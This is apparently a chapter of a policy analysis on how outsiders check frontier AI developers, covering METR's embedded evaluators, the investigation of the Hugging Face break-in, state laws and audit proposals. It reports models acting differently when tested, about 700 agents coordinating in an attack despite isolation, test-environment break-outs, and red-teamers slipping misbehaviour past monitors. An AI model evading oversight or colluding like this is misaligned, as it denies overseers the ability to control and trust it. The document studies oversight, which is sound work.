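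Agreement between scorecards is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some scorecards share sources. The Institute uses indicators and some evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, and takes its list of companies' safety research largely from AI Lab Watch. If SaferAI misread a framework, the same mistake could appear in both its rating and the Institute's.

### The companies' replies

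Google DeepMind made the most general objection after the Summer 2025 edition and a similar rating by SaferAI, when a spokesperson told the Guardian that the reports did not take account of all its safety work. This is certainly true, and it would be true of any company. The Institute's answer is the survey, where companies can describe unpublished work, though the graders may fairly discount work that nobody outside can examine.

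In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, a level that should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant the rule only for models that can also act on their own for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. They may well be right, but no independent body exists to settle the question before a release, so OpenAI's reading prevailed.

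xAI said that its honesty threshold did not apply to Grok Code Fast 1 because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a coding model, because it acts on computers instead of only answering questions. Her reply is the stronger one unless xAI can point to something in the framework that exempts coding models.

Anthropic's defence concerns the promises, not the scoring. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its original policy, said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous ability could have forced a very expensive slowdown. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. If he is right about the pressure, strict promises can make a company's test results less reliable, and scorecards that reward strict promises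 may make this worse. The Institute's panel answered that a pledge to pause has to bind a company whatever its competitors do, and that outsiders should verify it. These conditions would deal with Karnofsky's problem only if someone other than the company decided whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes that comparing companies will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Meta's improvement is consistent with this, though Meta was also preparing for new laws in Europe and the United States that require much of the same documentation. xAI's behaviour is less encouraging. It had the fourth-best score in December 2025, ahead of Meta (Fortune, 2025), but ignored the next survey, and its owner, SpaceX, still went public in June.

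## Checks by outsiders with access or legal powers

xAI could ignore the Future of Life Institute's survey because nobody could make it answer. Other outsiders have more to work with. Some study a developer from the inside with its permission, some receive reports that the law makes it file, and some can demand documents it would rather keep private. How much the public learns depends on who picks and pays these people, what they may see and what they may publish.

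Access matters because companies often hide their failures. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, lists half a century of corporate scandals, from the financial company Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew the truth well before outsiders did. He praises Anthropic for writing rules and explaining its decisions, but thinks monitoring is its weak point. Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

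### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic brought in six embedded evaluators from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture.

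Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, so readers would at least learn that something is missing and that METR thinks it matters.

Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. It also plans an intermediate level, at which evaluators would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge. A new evaluator therefore starts on terms that let the company suppress an embarrassing finding, and gets better terms only if the company agrees.

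As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Three weeks earlier, Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the sources' description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. METR's final terms are much closer to what Amodei had written than to the reported demands.

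The companies mainly worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having the developer's staff watch embedded teams as they worked and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The worry is reasonable, since outsiders with access are also a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. But barring evaluators from working at two developers would make the developers harder to compare, and a trade secret can also be evidence of danger.

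Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work full time inside large banks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says bank examination has large teams, rotating staff and decades of practice, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also work for the government, and their agencies can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can only publish, so someone else would have to impose any consequences.

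It is too early to judge what the arrangement adds. METR's *Updates* lists reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. But METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year by then, so the new reviews may contain nothing that depended on better access.

### OpenAI's matching pledge

By mid-October OpenAI had not presented a plan for the embedded evaluators Altman had promised to admit, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information from evaluators' reports but does not seek approval over their full text, and that it lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

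OpenAI has gone further in describing its own failures. In September it promised regular reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models and released six at once, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. The company chooses which incidents to include. California's attorney general has since alleged many more incidents, though the two counts may cover different kinds of event.

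OpenAI also let an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spend three weeks trying to defeat the system it uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. In October they reported several new vulnerabilities. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring in the same way and also found several. These tests are better evidence than a written policy because the monitors could have passed, but the testers still got through.

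Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company then approved which of its private facts could appear in the public report. xAI did not take part, although METR's *Featured Research* lists it among the companies that have provided access for METR's other work.

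### Who pays the evaluators

On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about 0.5% of its revenue at the 2026 pace. For comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

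According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. Anthropic wants governments or a pooled fund to pay in the long run. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can also assess other developers. But Accenture expects to invest $1 billion of its own money, and until a public fund exists, it can earn that money back only from developers.

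On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, evaluators should not belong to frontier developers, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI. If it does a significant part of that work for or with Anthropic, it fails the condition on other business.

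METR comes closer to meeting these conditions because it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. David Sacks and other critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even without such ties or company funding, an evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has a reason not to offend that company. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

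### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The best test so far of a voluntary check is the investigation that OpenAI invited after the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices and published their report on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in. The terms of the investigation are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

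OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for the data they wanted.

METR's team was due to spend two days on site. After it pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice, and the work took six days in all. For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit, it received 1,196, chosen by a broader search. If the team had stopped after two days, it would have based its conclusions on less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually saw.

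To read all the transcripts in six days, the three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, many of them millions of words long. They instead gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free use. But GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's own model, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR reported that its AI analysts made errors that the team missed for some time. METR noticed no case of the model lying, but could not rule that out.

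OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR stated at the top of the public report that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also changed the report's structure and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls, but it stood by its claims.

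The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR called its answers preliminary.

METR's report identifies no contradiction with OpenAI's own report, but that is weak confirmation, because METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI also drew partly on METR's work, so the two reports are not independent. The clearest difference between METR and OpenAI came earlier, when METR found that the first set of transcripts was incomplete and OpenAI supplied more. On several facts, such as the purpose of the research model, METR could only repeat what OpenAI had told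 it.

The scope also excluded much of what the public would need to judge OpenAI. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. The day before the first visit, METR had published its view that a thorough investigation would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

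A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a law that, after sufficiently serious incidents, would compel access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes without needing an airline's permission. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI widened the access when METR asked, and the public learned much more than OpenAI had to disclose. The investigation is good evidence about the scale of the incident but poor evidence about who or what was at fault.

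### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers all five frontier developers. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump has called it "morally binding".

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards.

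The one-page accord does not specify a common auditor, a testing method or how the outside reviews should work. Each company can apparently choose its own auditor, decide what the auditor sees and keep the findings private. The board committees also vary in strength. The foundation's committee at OpenAI can halt a release, but the members of any committee at Meta or SpaceX would depend on Zuckerberg or Musk for their seats.

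The signatures may still be useful because they give outsiders specific things to ask for. If a company has not named its outside auditor after a year, or its board committee has never met, it will have broken a public promise to the president.

The government also tests some models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Meta is not on the list, which is current to June 2026. The government picks and pays the testers, which removes one conflict of interest, but a company can decline to take part.

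### Audits and incident reports under state law

Illinois has gone furthest in making outside checks compulsory. SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. CSIS found that legislators in California and New York considered similar requirements but removed them, in New York after fierce opposition. Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators. A Michigan bill would also require audits, but it was far from passing in June. When the Illinois audits begin, developers will probably hire and pay the auditors themselves.

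California has also considered who may call themselves an AI auditor. AB 1405, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them in a public registry and take complaints of misconduct. The registry would help customers avoid bad auditors, but it would not make developers hire good ones, and the profession has not yet agreed on its exams.

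California's SB 53 relies on reports instead of audits. Shortly before the bill passed, legislators answered opponents by dropping audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowing several definitions (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). OpenAI earned $1 million, the new maximum fine, roughly every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

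California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents, so a company attacked by an AI agent does not have to wait for the developer to report the attack. New York's deadline for developers is 72 hours.

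But the definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on that exception. The agents were taking a hacking test rather than a deception test, which favours reporting, but OpenAI could argue that the risk of catastrophe had not materially risen.

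SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for the largest developers, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. This lets the state enforce promises that companies wrote themselves. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, that its framework was ambiguously worded, would probably fit this exemption even if its critics read the wording correctly.

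The public sees little of what California collects from AI developers. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and so are the summaries that large developers must send, usually every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents with the companies' names removed, so readers may not be able to tell whether several incidents involved the same developer.

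### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem before a regulator does, so protecting them may be more useful than any single report. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's disclosure rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these complaints and update the person who complained each month on what they have done in response.

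California's older whistleblower protections cover employees who report a breach of the law. SB 53 also protects some employees who report that a developer is endangering the public without breaking any law.

But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, would probably not have qualified. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, and METR's evaluators are not Anthropic employees, so the people with the most independent view of a developer seem to lack this protection. More than 200 researchers have signed the public letter on evaluators, which asks for protection from retaliation. The law also does not cover an employee who goes to a journalist, so even a successful complaint may be known only to the company and the state. New York's law has no whistleblower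 protection, according to CSIS.

### Demands that a company cannot refuse

Some authorities can demand information whether or not a developer agrees. The table shows how four such checks work.

| Check | Who investigates, and who pays | What they can obtain | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the EU AI Act | Commission staff or experts they appoint, at public expense | Documents, answers and access to a model for testing | Little by default, since the Act protects trade secrets |
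| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC staff, at public expense | Documents and written answers | Little until the FTC sues or publishes a report |
| Congress | Committee staff, at public expense | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Whatever the committee releases |
| Securities lawsuit | Shareholders' lawyers, who usually earn a fee only if they win | Internal documents, once a judge has refused to dismiss the case | Court filings, except those a judge seals |

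The European Commission has the strongest powers over safety. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's recent rate of revenue, 3% would be about $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the maximum fine under SB 53. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing to give information or giving misleading answers, as well as for unsafe conduct, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are too new to have much of a record. They also apply to models on sale in the EU, so they may not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

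The FTC enforces rules against deceiving consumers and against unfair competition. It can also order companies to answer questions for a study, as it did in January 2024 with Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. It published a staff report a year later. An FTC official has confirmed a wider inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If the earlier study is a guide, the public may wait a year for results. A company that breaks a safety promise to its customers could face a deception case, but the FTC has no general power to decide that a model is too dangerous.

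Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026), and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September. Painter's evidence came largely from access that OpenAI had granted, so Congress was still relying on a voluntary check. Congress would learn much more by subpoenaing the internal records that METR did not see.

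Federal law usually keeps shareholders' lawyers from obtaining a company's internal documents until a judge has ruled that their complaint is strong enough to proceed. They therefore need good evidence of a false statement before they can look for more, and it often comes from whistleblowers, leaks and published evaluations. Anthropic can now be sued over false statements in its prospectus, and share buyers who sue on that basis do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The same will apply to OpenAI when it lists.

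The government's most forceful intervention so far, the June export controls on Anthropic, used none of these routes. According to CSIS, the controls blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing the Mythos and Fable models. Officials can therefore restrict a frontier model quickly when they want to. But they used a law written to keep technology from foreigners, and they did not explain to the American public the tests or reasoning behind the decision.

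A law that forces a company to disclose information does not guarantee that the public will see it. METR needed OpenAI's permission, but its report told the public far more about the Hugging Face attack than a disclosure required by SB 53 would have, because METR wrote it for the public rather than for a state office.

### The comparison with financial audits

Several proposals for checking developers borrow from the rules on company accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Under the act, managers of a listed company must assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting are effective at keeping errors and fraud out of the accounts. At many companies, an independent auditor must also test those controls. The company must disclose any material weakness, meaning a flaw that could let a serious error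 through.

In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues for similar rules on AI safety controls. Her best example is the break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests. There had been four by then, and they followed miscommunication with an outside testing partner and failures to configure the test environments properly. An auditor could catch such failures without understanding Claude's reasoning, by asking who confirms that a test environment has no internet connection, looking for the signed record, and checking it against a sample of environments. Zhang also expects stock market listings to give ordinary savers a stake in preventing accidents, though only those that would reduce the share price.

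The comparison is weaker in several other respects.

- **Standards.** An accountant compares a company's figures with a thick book of public rules. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and SB 53 does not prescribe any for safety frameworks. An AI auditor may have to check a developer against a policy that the developer wrote and can change.
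- **People.** Accounting firms employ many thousands of trained auditors. METR has six people at Anthropic, and the Hugging Face team had three. Accenture's money could train more, but experts who understand frontier models can often earn more by building them.
- **Payment.** Companies pay their own financial auditors, and that has gone wrong before. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so an honest opinion put both at risk.
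- **Feedback.** Investors usually find out in the end if accounts were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year, and an incompetent auditor passes all of them. There would still be no catastrophe in 95% of years, so the auditor would look as good as a careful one.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act addressed the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors, and an AI law could copy its methods. An audit committee of directors, rather than managers, now hires the auditor, and the auditor is barred from selling that company many kinds of consulting. A public board, funded by fees on listed companies as a group, inspects the auditors. This arrangement is close to the pooled funding that Anthropic says it wants, and developers could start such a fund before any law required it.

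A law modelled on the Act would leave gaps. It would not cover OpenAI until the company lists. Newly listed companies do not have to report on their financial controls until their second annual report. On the same timetable, Anthropic's first safety audit would come in early 2028, about when the Illinois audits begin.

### Five claims and how to test them

An outsider can check a company's claim only if some record or experiment could show that it is false. Sometimes an archive is enough. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third level of its safety framework. In the 2023 version of the framework, Anthropic had promised to define the fourth level before a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the old and new versions and found that the new one lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised.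 Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did set thresholds for the fourth level. Readers could weigh both sides because Anthropic had kept its old policies online.

| Claim | What could refute it | Can outsiders get it today? |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety comes before profit" | Internal records of a release that managers rushed to protect revenue, against the advice of their safety staff | Rarely. Lawsuits sometimes bring such records out, and METR might see them at Anthropic |
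| "Our board can stop a release" | Minutes of a vote to delay a model that managers ignored, or a drill in which directors order an unannounced two-week hold and managers do not comply | No. OpenAI must meet California's attorney general every quarter, but in private |
| "We support regulation" | A letter, registered position or amendment against a binding bill that contains what the company has asked for | Mostly. Letters and positions are often public, but drafts that lobbyists send to legislators often are not |
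| "We follow our safety framework" | The version in force on the release date, set beside the test results and safeguards on that date | Partly. Anyone can compare published versions, but most test results come from the company |
| "We would catch our AI agents misbehaving" | An experiment in which outsiders try to get misbehaviour past the monitors and count how often they succeed | Partly. METR has tried this at Anthropic and OpenAI, but lists no such test at Google, Meta or xAI |
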